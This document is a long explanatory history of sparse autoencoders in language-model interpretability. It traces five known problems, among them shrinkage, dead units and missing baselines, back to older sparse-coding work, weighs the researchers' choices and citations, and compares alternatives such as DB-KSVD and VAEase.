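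*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. This can explain why a neuron responds to inputs that look unrelated. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the Gospel of John, and in both cases it makes the token "John" more likely.

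They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron that served one purpose in computer code and another in poetry would pass this test if it never mixed the two on a single input, even though a list of its strongest activations would look incoherent. The result is therefore compatible with the low ratings of 2023, which judged each neuron across many inputs. So a neuron can be a clear unit for explaining one particular prediction even if no single label describes it across all inputs.

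Shone and Dunlap also switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested whether neurons are useful. They selected neurons without training or labelled examples, using descriptions of what activates each neuron and what it adds to the output. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Trained classifiers also did best in the earlier SAE tests when labels were available. The neurons steered the model about as well as trained methods did, and they helped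 an auditor find hidden behaviors in fine-tuned models. Since neurons don't require a trained dictionary, an SAE used to search for unlabelled concepts now has to outperform them too.

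## Which older work the new field knew, cited and used

By 2015 researchers had described versions of all five problems in print. The main evidence of whether SAE researchers had read this work is what they cited, what they said about it and whom they thanked.

Eight works did the most to set the methods for SAEs on language models. "Toy Models of Superposition" and the Conjecture report appeared in 2022, and the papers led by Trenton Bricken and Hoagy Cunningham followed in 2023. The other four appeared in 2024: Wright and Sharkey's post on shrinkage and the papers that introduced Gated, TopK (k-sparse) and JumpReLU SAEs.

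### The debt to sparse coding

The new field openly took its general method from sparse coding. Bricken and colleagues wrote that their way of decomposing activations was not new, and that finding a sparse, overcomplete set of features was mathematically identical to classic dictionary learning. They referred readers to "Toy Models of Superposition" for background, including its related work on compressed sensing, sparse coding and theories of neural coding.

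Conjecture's report cites Olshausen and Field's 1996 paper and two signal-processing works, Chen et al. (2001) and Donoho et al. (2003). *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), by Cunningham and colleagues, cites "Efficient sparse coding algorithms", a paper from Andrew Ng's group at Stanford. In the Gated SAE paper, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues cite Olshausen and Field's 1997 paper and a 2010 textbook by Michael Elad, one of the inventors of K-SVD.

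### The bridge through word embeddings

Sparse coding had reached language research years before anyone trained an SAE on a transformer. Bricken and colleagues name most of the papers that brought it there:

| Work | What it decomposed | Method | Authors' background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faruqui and colleagues, 2015 | Word embeddings | Sparse coding with an L1 penalty | Language processing |
| Subramanian and colleagues, 2017 | Word embeddings | k-sparse autoencoder | Language processing |
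| Sanjeev Arora and colleagues, 2018 | Word embeddings | Sparse coding with K-SVD | Theoretical computer science |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Word embeddings | Dictionary learning | Sparse coding, with Olshausen as a co-author |
| Yun and colleagues, 2021 | Transformer activations | Dictionary learning | Sparse coding, with Olshausen and Yann LeCun as co-authors |

Sanjeev Arora and some of the same colleagues had also proved results about sparse coding algorithms. Their 2018 paper argued that the different meanings of a word such as "tie" lie in superposition within its single vector, and that sparse coding can recover them. A similar argument later led researchers to apply SAEs to language models.

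The 2021 paper has the most direct link to the older research because Olshausen and LeCun co-wrote it. Olshausen had introduced sparse coding for natural images, and LeCun had helped develop the fast encoders of 2008 and 2010. Their paper applied dictionary learning to transformers two years before Anthropic's report. Bricken and colleagues cite it, as do Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues.

These papers passed on the method, but applying it to word embeddings revealed little about its problems. A vocabulary is small enough to search for each word's code separately, so a fast encoder was convenient but not necessary. Shrinkage was also hard to notice, because Faruqui and colleagues tested interpretability with each dimension's highest-scoring words, and subtracting the same amount from every active word's score doesn't change their order.

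### Drafts, comments and conversations

SAE researchers also learned from one another before publication. Conjecture's report thanks Trenton Bricken for comments. In the discussion below it, an Anthropic researcher wrote that their team was working on very similar things, also with autoencoders, but had not looked at dead neurons. Anthropic's report, published in October 2023, includes a detailed procedure for reviving dead neurons.

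Cunningham and colleagues thank Arthur Conmy, who later co-led the Gated SAE paper, and Leo Gao, Henk Tillman and Jeff Wu, who later worked on TopK SAEs. Cunningham and several co-authors also commented on Anthropic's report, by Bricken and colleagues. Of the 15 people whom Bricken and colleagues thank for detailed comments, only Olshausen had helped create sparse coding.

A warning can therefore have spread through the field without leaving a citation.

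### The five problems compared

Besides *carried over* and *rediscovered*, the comparison needs another category, *known but not acted on*, for a problem that researchers recognized but did not address at first.

| Problem | Earliest clear statement found | First report for SAEs on language models | First modern citation of older work | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinkage | Tibshirani, 1996 | Wright and Sharkey, February 2024 | Wright and Sharkey, citing the Lasso | Rediscovered |
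| Weak encoder | Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2008 | Bricken and colleagues, October 2023 | Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, citing search algorithms but not the fast encoders | Known but not acted on |
| Dead units | Rumelhart and Zipser, 1986 | Conjecture, late 2022 | Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, citing K-SVD for another reason | Problem carried over, replacement rule rediscovered |
| Sparsity level | Ramírez and Sapiro, 2011 | Conjecture, late 2022 | Bricken and colleagues, citing Makhzani and Frey | k-sparse method carried over |
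| Missing baselines | Coates and colleagues, 2011 | Bricken and colleagues, October 2023 | None in the Gated or JumpReLU papers | Probably rediscovered |

The citation column is the least certain, because an earlier post or a less prominent paper may have made the same connection.

### Shrinkage and the separate threshold

In the discussion below Conjecture's report, people worked out shrinkage for themselves. Looking back after the two 2023 papers, one of the report's authors wrote that the L1 penalty should make coefficients systematically too small, and that this had already come up "in private correspondence". A reader who had until then believed that an L1 penalty was ideal for finding sparse codes replied with an example. If an SAE with one feature has to reconstruct the number 2, and its loss is the squared error plus the size of its output, the best output is 1.5. This is the Lasso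 calculation with λ = 1, but neither of them mentioned the Lasso.

The reader's earlier belief is true of a closely related problem in compressed sensing, where the goal is often to find the code with the smallest L1 norm among those that reconstruct the input exactly. With one feature, exact reconstruction requires a coefficient of 2, so there is no shrinkage. Shrinkage appears when training can trade some reconstruction error for a smaller penalty, as in an SAE.

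Conjecture's report supported its method with a textbook proof that L1 minimization can recover sparse combinations. Such proofs usually begin with the exact version of the problem, which may be why the team found no warning in its reading. However, Chen et al., whom the report also cites, cover a version for noisy data that is the same optimization problem as the Lasso.

Wright and Sharkey linked shrinkage to older work in statistics in the appendix to their February 2024 post. Two months later, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues wrote that shrinkage is built into the Lasso and well studied in statistics, and credited Wright and Sharkey with raising awareness of it. Interpretability researchers had rediscovered the problem, but they identified its older source almost as soon as they published on it.

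In the JumpReLU paper of July 2024, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues cite only the two SAE works from earlier that year for the harm done by the L1 penalty, and no longer cite that source. Six of the seven authors had also written the Gated SAE paper, so they knew about the Lasso, although the later reference list does not show it.

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues write that the gate they used to separate detection from measurement was inspired by gated linear units, a type of neural-network layer in which one set of values controls how much of another passes through. They don't cite Konda and colleagues, who had separated the same two jobs in 2014.

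It does include K-SVD, which the authors compare with their design because it also learns a dictionary in two stages. In the acknowledgments, they thank Romeo Valentin for conversations that got them thinking about K-SVD in the context of SAEs and inspired part of the work, though they don't specify which part. The description of the gate mentions only gated linear units, so without the acknowledgment readers couldn't tell that K-SVD influenced the project.

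The Gated SAE paper credits the equivalent JumpReLU function to Erichson et al. (2019), who had proposed it as a defense against adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an input to fool a network. Three months later, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues acknowledged in both the introduction and the related-work section of their paper that the function had appeared earlier as Konda and colleagues' TRec.

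The group had therefore published an equivalent design before it cited TRec, and nothing in either paper suggests that TRec influenced the design. The later paper cites Konda and colleagues only for the function. It also makes their central point that deciding whether a feature is active differs from estimating its strength, but it doesn't connect that point to them. Glen Taggart independently arrived at a similar function for SAEs in the same spring. The separate threshold is best classified as rediscovered, with credit added afterwards.

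### The one-pass encoder

Anthropic's researchers knew that their encoder was weaker than a search. Many of them had tried both traditional dictionary learning and SAEs on toy problems and on small networks trained to recognize handwritten digits. Bricken and colleagues report that the standard methods had significant problems with overfitting. They deliberately accepted the gap between the encoder and a search, called the amortization gap, because the encoder scales better and a search might be too strong. The weakness was therefore known but not acted on.

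Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues took a similar position six months later. They called SAEs a weak algorithm for finding sparse codes and said the underlying problem was well studied, but left stronger methods out of their main experiments. They considered it an important open question whether Anthropic was right to worry about stronger methods.

Lewis Smith used gradient pursuit, a 2008 algorithm that builds on one from 1993, to search with an SAE's dictionary. Smith used it to evaluate SAEs, not to train them, and chose it partly because it needs only matrix multiplications, which run efficiently on the chips that researchers use for language models.

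Neither the Gated SAE paper nor the JumpReLU paper cites the 2008 and 2010 papers on fast encoders. Those papers measured how much accuracy is lost when an encoder replaces the search, and proposed a compromise, an encoder with a few built-in search steps. The modern papers discuss a single pass and a full search, but not that compromise. LeCun co-wrote both early papers and the 2021 transformer paper that Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues cite, so a reader could have found the early papers through his previous work, though perhaps not by reading about interpretability.

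### Dead units

Conjecture's researchers introduced dead neurons as "one of the classic problems" with ReLU activations and correctly explained why such neurons receive no gradient. They gave no source, which is normal for material taught in machine-learning courses. The problem reached them as common knowledge, and they may never have read the 1980s work on competitive learning.

Bricken and colleagues credit Bricken and Adly Templeton with introducing neuron resampling as a remedy for dead neurons. They relate it to the lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that large networks train well partly because a few of their random starting weights happen to be in good positions. Resampling would give the SAE more chances to find such positions. They also say that their findings about what causes dead neurons agree with earlier research by Bricken and others. They do not mention K-SVD in their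 description of resampling, though its rule for replacing unused directions is nearly the same.

Later authors cited K-SVD without connecting its replacement rule to the revival of dead features. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues discuss the 2006 algorithm in their related-work section because of its two stages. In an appendix on training, they explain that they revived dead features mostly by following Anthropic's procedure, which closely resembles K-SVD's replacement rule. Gao and colleagues also cite K-SVD, for the idea of refitting coefficients once the active features are known.

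The replacement rule counts as rediscovered, but with some doubt. Anthropic's team had tried classic dictionary-learning methods, and software for these methods often includes such a rule. For example, scikit-learn, a popular Python library, replaces almost unused directions with training examples. Someone on the team could have seen the idea there and later thought of it again without remembering the source.

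### The sparsity level

Anthropic's researchers knew of Makhzani and Frey's k-sparse autoencoder in 2023 but associated it with a different problem. Bricken and colleagues mention the work in a passage on disentanglement, which aims to learn representations where each dimension stands for one property of the data. They explain that disentanglement research typically looks for as many properties as there are dimensions, whereas superposition involves more properties than dimensions.

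Makhzani and Frey's network for handwritten digits had 1,000 hidden units for images of 784 pixels, so its dictionary was overcomplete and that description does not fit it. Its structure was already close to that of the SAE Anthropic was using.

The passage groups disentanglement with architectural approaches, which change a network to make its neurons easier to interpret. Anthropic had spent considerable time on these approaches and given up. Brian Chen had trained language models whose neurons typically fired one at a time, but the neurons still responded to unrelated things. The report therefore places the k-sparse autoencoder among methods the team had given up on. But keeping only the k largest activations can also work in a separate autoencoder, trained on a finished model without changing it.

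Bricken and colleagues cited the same design twice, once as disentanglement and once as dictionary learning, apparently without noticing the link. Their passage on dictionary learning cites Subramanian and colleagues' work on word embeddings and describes the network used there as a sparse autoencoder. That network was a k-sparse autoencoder of Makhzani and Frey's type, which the report cites under disentanglement.

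Gao and colleagues applied the k-sparse design to language models eight months later and fully credited its source. As with the Lasso, later work then stopped citing the older source. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues compare their SAEs with k-sparse ones but cite only Gao and colleagues for the design.

The design still leaves researchers to choose k. Bricken and colleagues had hoped to judge their dictionaries with an information-based measure, similar to the description length that Ramírez and Sapiro used in 2011, but they reported no compelling signs that it worked on real data. They do not say where they got the idea, so they may have taken it from earlier work or rediscovered it.

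### Baselines

In their first report, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic included a strong control, an SAE trained on a transformer with random weights. They concluded that the result fits the hypothesis that dictionary learning picks up features of the dataset, not of the transformer's own representations. Saxe and colleagues had used random weights in 2011 to separate the effect of a network's architecture from that of training. The appendix on Anthropic's control does not mention any earlier use of the technique.

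In 2024, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues used another random baseline, an untrained JumpReLU SAE. They tested how well a language model could predict its features' activations from written explanations. The predictions were markedly worse than for trained SAEs, but their average correlation with the real activations was clearly above zero. Their paper doesn't cite any of the 2011 studies of random features either.

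The field's standard reference for the sparse autoencoder is a set of lecture notes that Andrew Ng wrote for a Stanford course in 2011. Both the Gated SAE paper and the JumpReLU paper cite the notes. That same year, Ng and Adam Coates published the comparisons in which k-means beat the sparse autoencoder and randomly chosen patches worked as well as a learned dictionary, but neither paper cites those comparisons.

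The baselines were probably rediscovered, but the evidence for this is weaker than for the other problems. Randomizing part of a system is a common precaution in machine learning, so researchers can think of it without reading any particular paper.

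## What the record says about research taste

The history of the five problems is also evidence of how well researchers chose their problems, methods, comparisons and reading. Researchers call this kind of judgment taste. Chris Olah, whose team at Anthropic produced the 2023 report on SAEs, defined it in *Research Taste Exercises* (2021) as roughly the ability to choose good problems. Neel Nanda uses the word more broadly, to include judging which anomalies deserve attention and which experiments will give a clear answer.

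Researchers may have rediscovered old results because they neglected work they should have read. They may also have been right to try a simple method first and repair it later, or the old work may have been little use for their purpose. Each explanation could fit some of the five problems but not others.

### The charge of avoidable reinvention

In February 2023 Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argued in *EIS V: Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research* that interpretability researchers concerned with safety had "reinvented, reframed, or renamed" several existing lines of work. One example was superposition, because other researchers had studied mixed representations since 2012 under the name "entanglement". Casper thought the separate vocabularies had kept the two groups apart. Another example was an activation function that makes neurons compete so that they become easier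 to interpret. The network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest had already used a form of this competition.

Casper had often heard people in this community advise junior researchers to start projects instead of reading much. In a survey Casper co-wrote, only 4 of 21 subsections contained a significant amount of the community's work, so people in the community could easily miss most of the field.

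*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces how the separation arose. Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 for reverse-engineering the computations inside image-recognition networks. The new field turned to language models in 2021, but natural language processing researchers had been studying the insides of such models since 2016 and had held a popular workshop on the subject since 2018. Until mid-2023, the newcomers shared most of their work on forums, in chat groups and at invitation-only meetings, where many established researchers never saw it. Popular introductory tutorials often began their account of the literature in 2021 or 2022.

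Probing research in natural language processing is a close precedent for the trouble with SAE baselines. Researchers had trained probes to find linguistic information in a model's activations. By 2019 they had found that many probing methods seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones, and they began to demand better baselines. In 2023 Anthropic's random transformer likewise got a higher median interpretability score than its trained one. The probing results were then only four or five years old and concerned language, so they were much easier to connect with SAEs than the 2011 studies of image features.

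The split between the two communities explains less about the other problems. The warnings about shrinkage, weak encoders and dead units came from statistics, signal processing and image recognition, and the work on sparse word embeddings had revealed little about these problems. The literature on entanglement that Casper recommended might not have helped much either. Anthropic's team knew some of that literature and had classed the k-sparse autoencoder as part of it, which may be why they overlooked the k-sparse design for their own SAE.

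### A request for a concrete case

One reader replied to Casper that different groups often study the same topic in different words, and that this is normal. To show harm, the reader wrote, Casper needed an example of needless confusion or of someone claiming work was new when it already existed in another paper. The reader added that nobody can engage with an entire literature, that much communication between researchers is invisible, and that people who share a topic seldom do exactly the same technical work.

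The five problems include examples of duplicated work but no clear case of a false claim to novelty. The closest is neuron resampling, which Anthropic's report presents as the team's own without mentioning the similar rule in K-SVD. But the report does not say that dictionary learning lacked such a rule. The other rediscoveries are weaker cases, because Wright and Sharkey credited the Lasso themselves and DeepMind's researchers soon credited TRec.

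The evidence of needless confusion is better. If Anthropic's team had recognized the k-sparse autoencoder as an alternative to the L1 penalty, the field might have had k-sparse SAEs up to eight months before OpenAI's researchers introduced them in June 2024.

### The case for trying the simple method first

Anthropic's choice of a one-pass encoder had some support in the older literature. In 2013 Makhzani and Frey recommended their k-sparse autoencoder for problems too large for conventional sparse coding. Anthropic had billions of activations to process. A fast, flawed method could show whether the approach worked at all, and researchers could then repair the flaws that turned out to matter.

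Readers made a similar argument in May 2024, after Anthropic applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet. In *EIS XIII* (2024), Casper wrote that Anthropic had relied on selected examples and had not shown that SAEs beat other methods at practical tasks, but that SAE research was not misguided. One commenter replied that it was important to know whether the technique worked on larger models, and that independent researchers could run some of the missing comparisons but not the scaling experiment.

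If this defense is right, remedies should have followed soon after the problems began to limit results. The table counts the months from both Conjecture's report in December 2022 and Anthropic's in October 2023.

| Problem | Response | Date | Months after Conjecture | Months after Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead units | Neuron resampling | October 2023 | 10 | 0 |
| Shrinkage | Rescaling a trained SAE | February 2024 | 14 | 4 |
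| Shrinkage | Gated SAE | April 2024 | 16 | 6 |
| Weak encoder | Search with an SAE's dictionary, for evaluation | April 2024 | 16 | 6 |
| Sparsity level | k-sparse SAE | June 2024 | 18 | 8 |
| Missing baselines | DeepMind's comparison with linear probes | March 2025 | 27 | 17 |

The defense is strong for dead units and shrinkage. It is weaker for the sparsity level, because the k-sparse design lets researchers set k but gives no guidance on which value to choose. Searching with an SAE's dictionary did not change how anyone trained an SAE. Baselines took longest, although a linear probe is among the least demanding methods in the table.

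The difference probably comes from how easy each problem is to notice. Anyone who trains an SAE can count its dead units and measure its reconstruction error, and both numbers look bad when something is wrong. A missing baseline gives no such warning, because training still goes smoothly and the features still look interesting. Nanda describes the same difficulty in *My research process key mindsets truth seeking*: "Insufficient skepticism doesn't feel like insufficient skepticism from the inside." It is therefore reasonable to deal with dead units only once they cause trouble, but a poor idea to wait for signs of trouble before adding a baseline.

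### Results obtained for a different purpose

Before 2015, researchers usually judged features by how well they supported a classifier, but what helps a classifier can make an explanation worse. Konda and colleagues removed their thresholds before classification, Makhzani and Frey let more units be active, and Kavukcuoglu and colleagues found that approximate codes worked better than exact ones. Someone who relied on these results in 2023 might have concluded that a weak encoder was harmless and that faint extra activations were helpful.

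None of this work offered a way to tell a good explanation of a model from a bad one. An image classifier that uses the wrong features can still give the right answers, and its designers may have no reason to care. Interpretability researchers want to know which features the model uses, but they can't determine this from a set of labelled photographs.

Early sparse autoencoder research applies to language models more directly on some problems than on others. An L1 penalty shrinks a coefficient by the same amount whether the input is an image patch or a language model's activation vector, and a unit that never fires gets no gradient in either case, so the early warnings about both problems still applied. The old way of choosing the sparsity level didn't carry over because it relied on classification accuracy. Comparing against baselines was still good practice, though the earlier results had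 to be checked again. The success of k-means on photographs doesn't show that it would work on language models, but it is a reason to test it.

### Would K-SVD have done better?

Anthropic's choice of a simple encoder would look worse if an older algorithm had found better features with a practical amount of compute. Valentin, Katz and colleagues (2025) tested this in *DB-KSVD* by adapting K-SVD to language models. A year earlier, the Gated SAE paper had thanked Romeo Valentin for conversations about K-SVD.

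According to Valentin and colleagues, earlier implementations had handled only hundreds of dimensions and tens of thousands of samples. They used matching pursuit to find the codes and made three main changes:

- **Faster search:** The program computes the overlaps between all pairs of directions once, along with each input's match with every direction. Each step of the search can then look up the numbers it needs and subtract, with no new matrix multiplication.
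- **Parallel updates:** The original algorithm updates directions one after another. The new version updates up to 128 at once on separate processor threads, then shares the results.
- **Batches:** Each round uses a subset of the data, typically 65,536 activation vectors.

With these changes and k = 20, learning 4,096 directions from 2.6 million activations of Gemma 2 2B took about eight minutes without a graphics processor. Valentin and colleagues estimated that ordinary K-SVD would have taken more than 30 days.

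Little in the method depended on discoveries made after 2023, so Anthropic's team could probably have built something like it, at least for the dictionaries in its first report. Researchers had published a similar shortcut for matching pursuit in 1997, and mini-batches are standard in machine learning. But the table of overlaps grows with the square of the number of directions. At four bytes per number, it would take about 69 gigabytes for Anthropic's largest dictionary of 2023, which had 131,072 directions, and about 1,000 terabytes for OpenAI's largest SAE of 2024, which had 16 million. Scaling K-SVD that far would require a different shortcut, so the argument from scale was sound for the larger models that came next.

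DB-KSVD's features were about as good as those of SAEs. On six SAEBench measures, it beat the standard ReLU SAE on almost everything except automated interpretability. It was also generally competitive with newer SAE designs, with the same exception.

Valentin and colleagues also tested two image models, DINOv2-S with 384 dimensions and DINOv2-B with 768, using dictionaries of 4,096 directions. They used the same matching pursuit search with the k-sparse SAE's dictionary, so these results compare the dictionaries without the SAE's encoder. Probing accuracy is measured with the single best feature for each category, and interpretability is the correlation between a feature's activations and how well images match its written description. The results are for k = 32.

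| Measure | SAE on DINOv2-S | DB-KSVD on DINOv2-S | SAE on DINOv2-B | DB-KSVD on DINOv2-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.812 | 0.875 | 0.794 | 0.817 |
| Probing accuracy | 0.915 | 0.851 | 0.932 | 0.893 |
| Interpretability | 0.723 | 0.817 | 0.797 | 0.802 |

K-SVD reconstructed the activations better, but the SAE's features were better at picking out single categories. Part of the difference may come from the signs of the coefficients, about half of which were negative in DB-KSVD, compared with about 5% in the SAE. A direction that can have positive or negative coefficients can represent two opposite things, which helps reconstruction but could make it a less specific detector.

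Valentin and colleagues suggest that K-SVD and the SAE, though very different methods, may score alike because both are close to the best possible result. But the benchmark may also be too insensitive to separate them, since partly random SAEs have come close to trained ones on some of the same kinds of measure. Barin-Pacela and colleagues' 2026 results on artificial data suggest that SAE dictionaries can be far from correct. Matching scores do not show that the two methods found the same features. Comparing the directions in their dictionaries one by one would test this more directly.

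On this evidence, Anthropic lost little by choosing an SAE over K-SVD. Still, the belief that K-SVD cannot scale has lasted too long. In September 2026, 16 months after DB-KSVD appeared, *LLM Inference in a Flash!* still described classical dictionary learning as often requiring too much computation for language-model activations. Its method combines the two traditions by finding each code with a fixed procedure instead of a trained encoder and training the dictionary with open-source SAE software. Because the goal is to compress the keys and values that a language model stores while it generates text, the features don't need to be interpretable.

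### A better design from old parts

The most serious evidence against the 2023 design comes from outside sparse coding. In *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared autoencoders to horseshoe crabs, which have hardly changed over the ages. They combined an SAE with a variational autoencoder (VAE), a design from 2014. A VAE's encoder gives each hidden unit an average value and an amount of random noise.

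A VAE can switch off a unit by filling it with noise, and the decoder then learns to set that unit's weights to zero. But those weights are the same for every input, so a unit ignored for one input tends to be ignored for all of them. An SAE for a language model needs different features for different tokens. Lu and colleagues therefore multiplied each unit's value by 1 − σ, where σ is the size of its noise. This reduces a unit that is pure noise (σ near 1) to almost zero and leaves a unit that carries information (σ near 0) nearly unchanged. The resulting model, VAEase, can use different units for each input and has no sparsity penalty or k to set.

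They trained it and several alternatives on about 2.1 million activations from a Pythia model:

| Method | Reconstruction error | Average active units |
|---|---|---|
| SAE with L1 penalty | 46.2 | 38.2 |
| SAE with logarithmic penalty | 45.1 | 58.2 |
| k-sparse SAE | 45.1 | 30.0 |
| Ordinary VAE | 48.0 | 87.9 |
| VAEase | 39.5 | 22.5 |

VAEase had 12% less error than the k-sparse SAE while using 25% fewer active units. On artificial data made of three four-dimensional subspaces, it used five, four and four units, while the k-sparse SAE used ten, ten and seven. Lu and colleagues left interpretability out of scope, so these results don't show whether the features would be easier to understand. They also tested activations from only one layer of one language model.

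The result suggests that the standard SAE could be improved and that the main ingredient for doing so had been available since 2014. But the ordinary VAE did worse than every SAE in the table, so reading about it would not have been enough. Someone still had to work out what was wrong with it and add the missing factor.

### Warnings that mattered less

The five warnings that came true are easier to pick out now than they were in 2023, when they appeared among many others, some of which looked more alarming.

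Finding the sparsest code is NP-hard, but that is a worst-case result and doesn't establish how hard typical inputs are. Using stored overlaps, Valentin and colleagues could usually find a usable code in less than a millisecond.

Another concerned coherence, the largest similarity μ between any two directions, which also limits Makhzani and Frey's guarantee for one-pass encoders. A standard theorem gives a similar guarantee for common search methods if the number of active features satisfies

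k < ½(1 + 1/μ)

For 16,384 directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, μ cannot be lower than about 0.019, so the guarantee covers at most 26 active features. Some directions in the 4,096-direction DB-KSVD dictionaries were almost identical, which makes μ nearly 1 and leaves no guarantee. Yet these dictionaries scored about as well as SAEs with k as high as 80. Gao and colleagues cite a 2009 coherence analysis of iterative thresholding, so they evidently knew of this kind of result, but they still scaled up their SAEs.

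Coherence was still useful as a rough diagnostic. When Valentin and colleagues trained the dictionary in nested parts, an idea borrowed from Matryoshka SAEs, the directions overlapped less. Interpretability also improved with 4,096 directions, though not significantly with 16,384.

Theory also suggested that the number of samples needed to identify a dictionary grows with the square of its size. Going from 4,096 to 16,384 directions would then require 16 times as much data. But DB-KSVD's reconstruction error leveled off after about 1.3 million samples at both sizes. The predicted data requirement may still matter, because a dictionary can reconstruct activations well without having the right directions.

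SAEs that use hard selection, such as k-sparse and JumpReLU SAEs, lack the smoothness and convexity that statisticians valued in the L1 penalty, but they train well and generally outperform SAEs that use that penalty. A cautious reader of the older literature could have rejected them for lacking those properties.

Some old remedies, such as the 1988 "conscience" mechanism, would have been harmful if copied directly, because they make rare features fire too often.

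### What a cheap experiment could have settled

All of these warnings came from respectable papers, so a reader in 2023 could not have ranked them by source. But researchers could have tested several of them on artificial data, and Conjecture already had a suitable dataset in late 2022, built from 512 random directions in 256 dimensions.

For so many random directions, the closest pair typically has a similarity of about 0.27. At that similarity, the coherence theorem guarantees recovery only when at most two features are active. Conjecture's SAE recovered the directions almost completely with about five active features, so its results had already shown that the theorem's worst-case limit was a poor guide to ordinary performance.

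Conjecture's researchers could have found shrinkage in the same data. They knew how strongly each feature was present in every sample, but their main score compared only the directions of the learned and true features. Plotting the learned activations against the true strengths would have shown that the activations were consistently too low. This would have taken little work, but someone first had to suspect that the magnitudes were wrong. Anyone familiar with the Lasso could have suspected it, because the Lasso's L1 penalty also shrinks the coefficients it estimates.

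Artificial data can't replace a baseline on the real task, because it doesn't show whether the model's own activations have the assumed structure. Anthropic's result with the random transformer was the decisive clue about baselines.

### Problem, method, baseline and reading

The choice of problem is the easiest of these judgments to defend. In 2023 the median neuron in Anthropic's small transformer was uninterpretable, so researchers had good reason to look for better units. The 2026 work on neurons weakens that reason, but much of that work depends on AI agents that can describe large numbers of neurons and on methods nobody had in 2023.

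The choice of method also looks reasonable for a single team, given the results of DB-KSVD, but it is harder to defend so many teams making the same choice. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe a flurry of follow-up work after Anthropic's report. A published summary of Robert Wiblin's podcast interview with Nanda calls SAEs the field's biggest bet and says they have not lived up to initial expectations. The scaling argument applied to a few companies with large models, while most other researchers could have spent more time on comparisons or alternatives.

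Researchers showed their weakest judgment in handling baselines. Anthropic's team deserves credit for running and publishing a control that made its own interpretability score look less informative. Nanda's definition of taste includes knowing which anomalies to pursue, but no one systematically followed up on this control's result until 2025. An outsider could also see in advance which evidence would be missing. In May 2024 Casper published ten predictions about Anthropic's next SAE paper, and exactly those he thought more likely than not came true. Among other omissions, the paper did not show that SAEs could compete with other methods at finding and removing a harmful behavior.

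When researchers finally compared SAEs with simple alternatives, their conclusions changed. Kantamneni and colleagues at first found SAEs promising for detecting spurious correlations, spotting poor-quality datasets and training probes on several tokens at once, but they then got similar results with simple methods that did not use SAEs.

Researchers' choice of reading affected what the field remembered more than how quickly it made the technical fixes. The founding reports credited sparse coding, but *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, an essay by an interpretability researcher, says two teams "invented sparse autoencoders" in 2023. If researchers date the method to that year, they have no reason to look for its known faults in older work.
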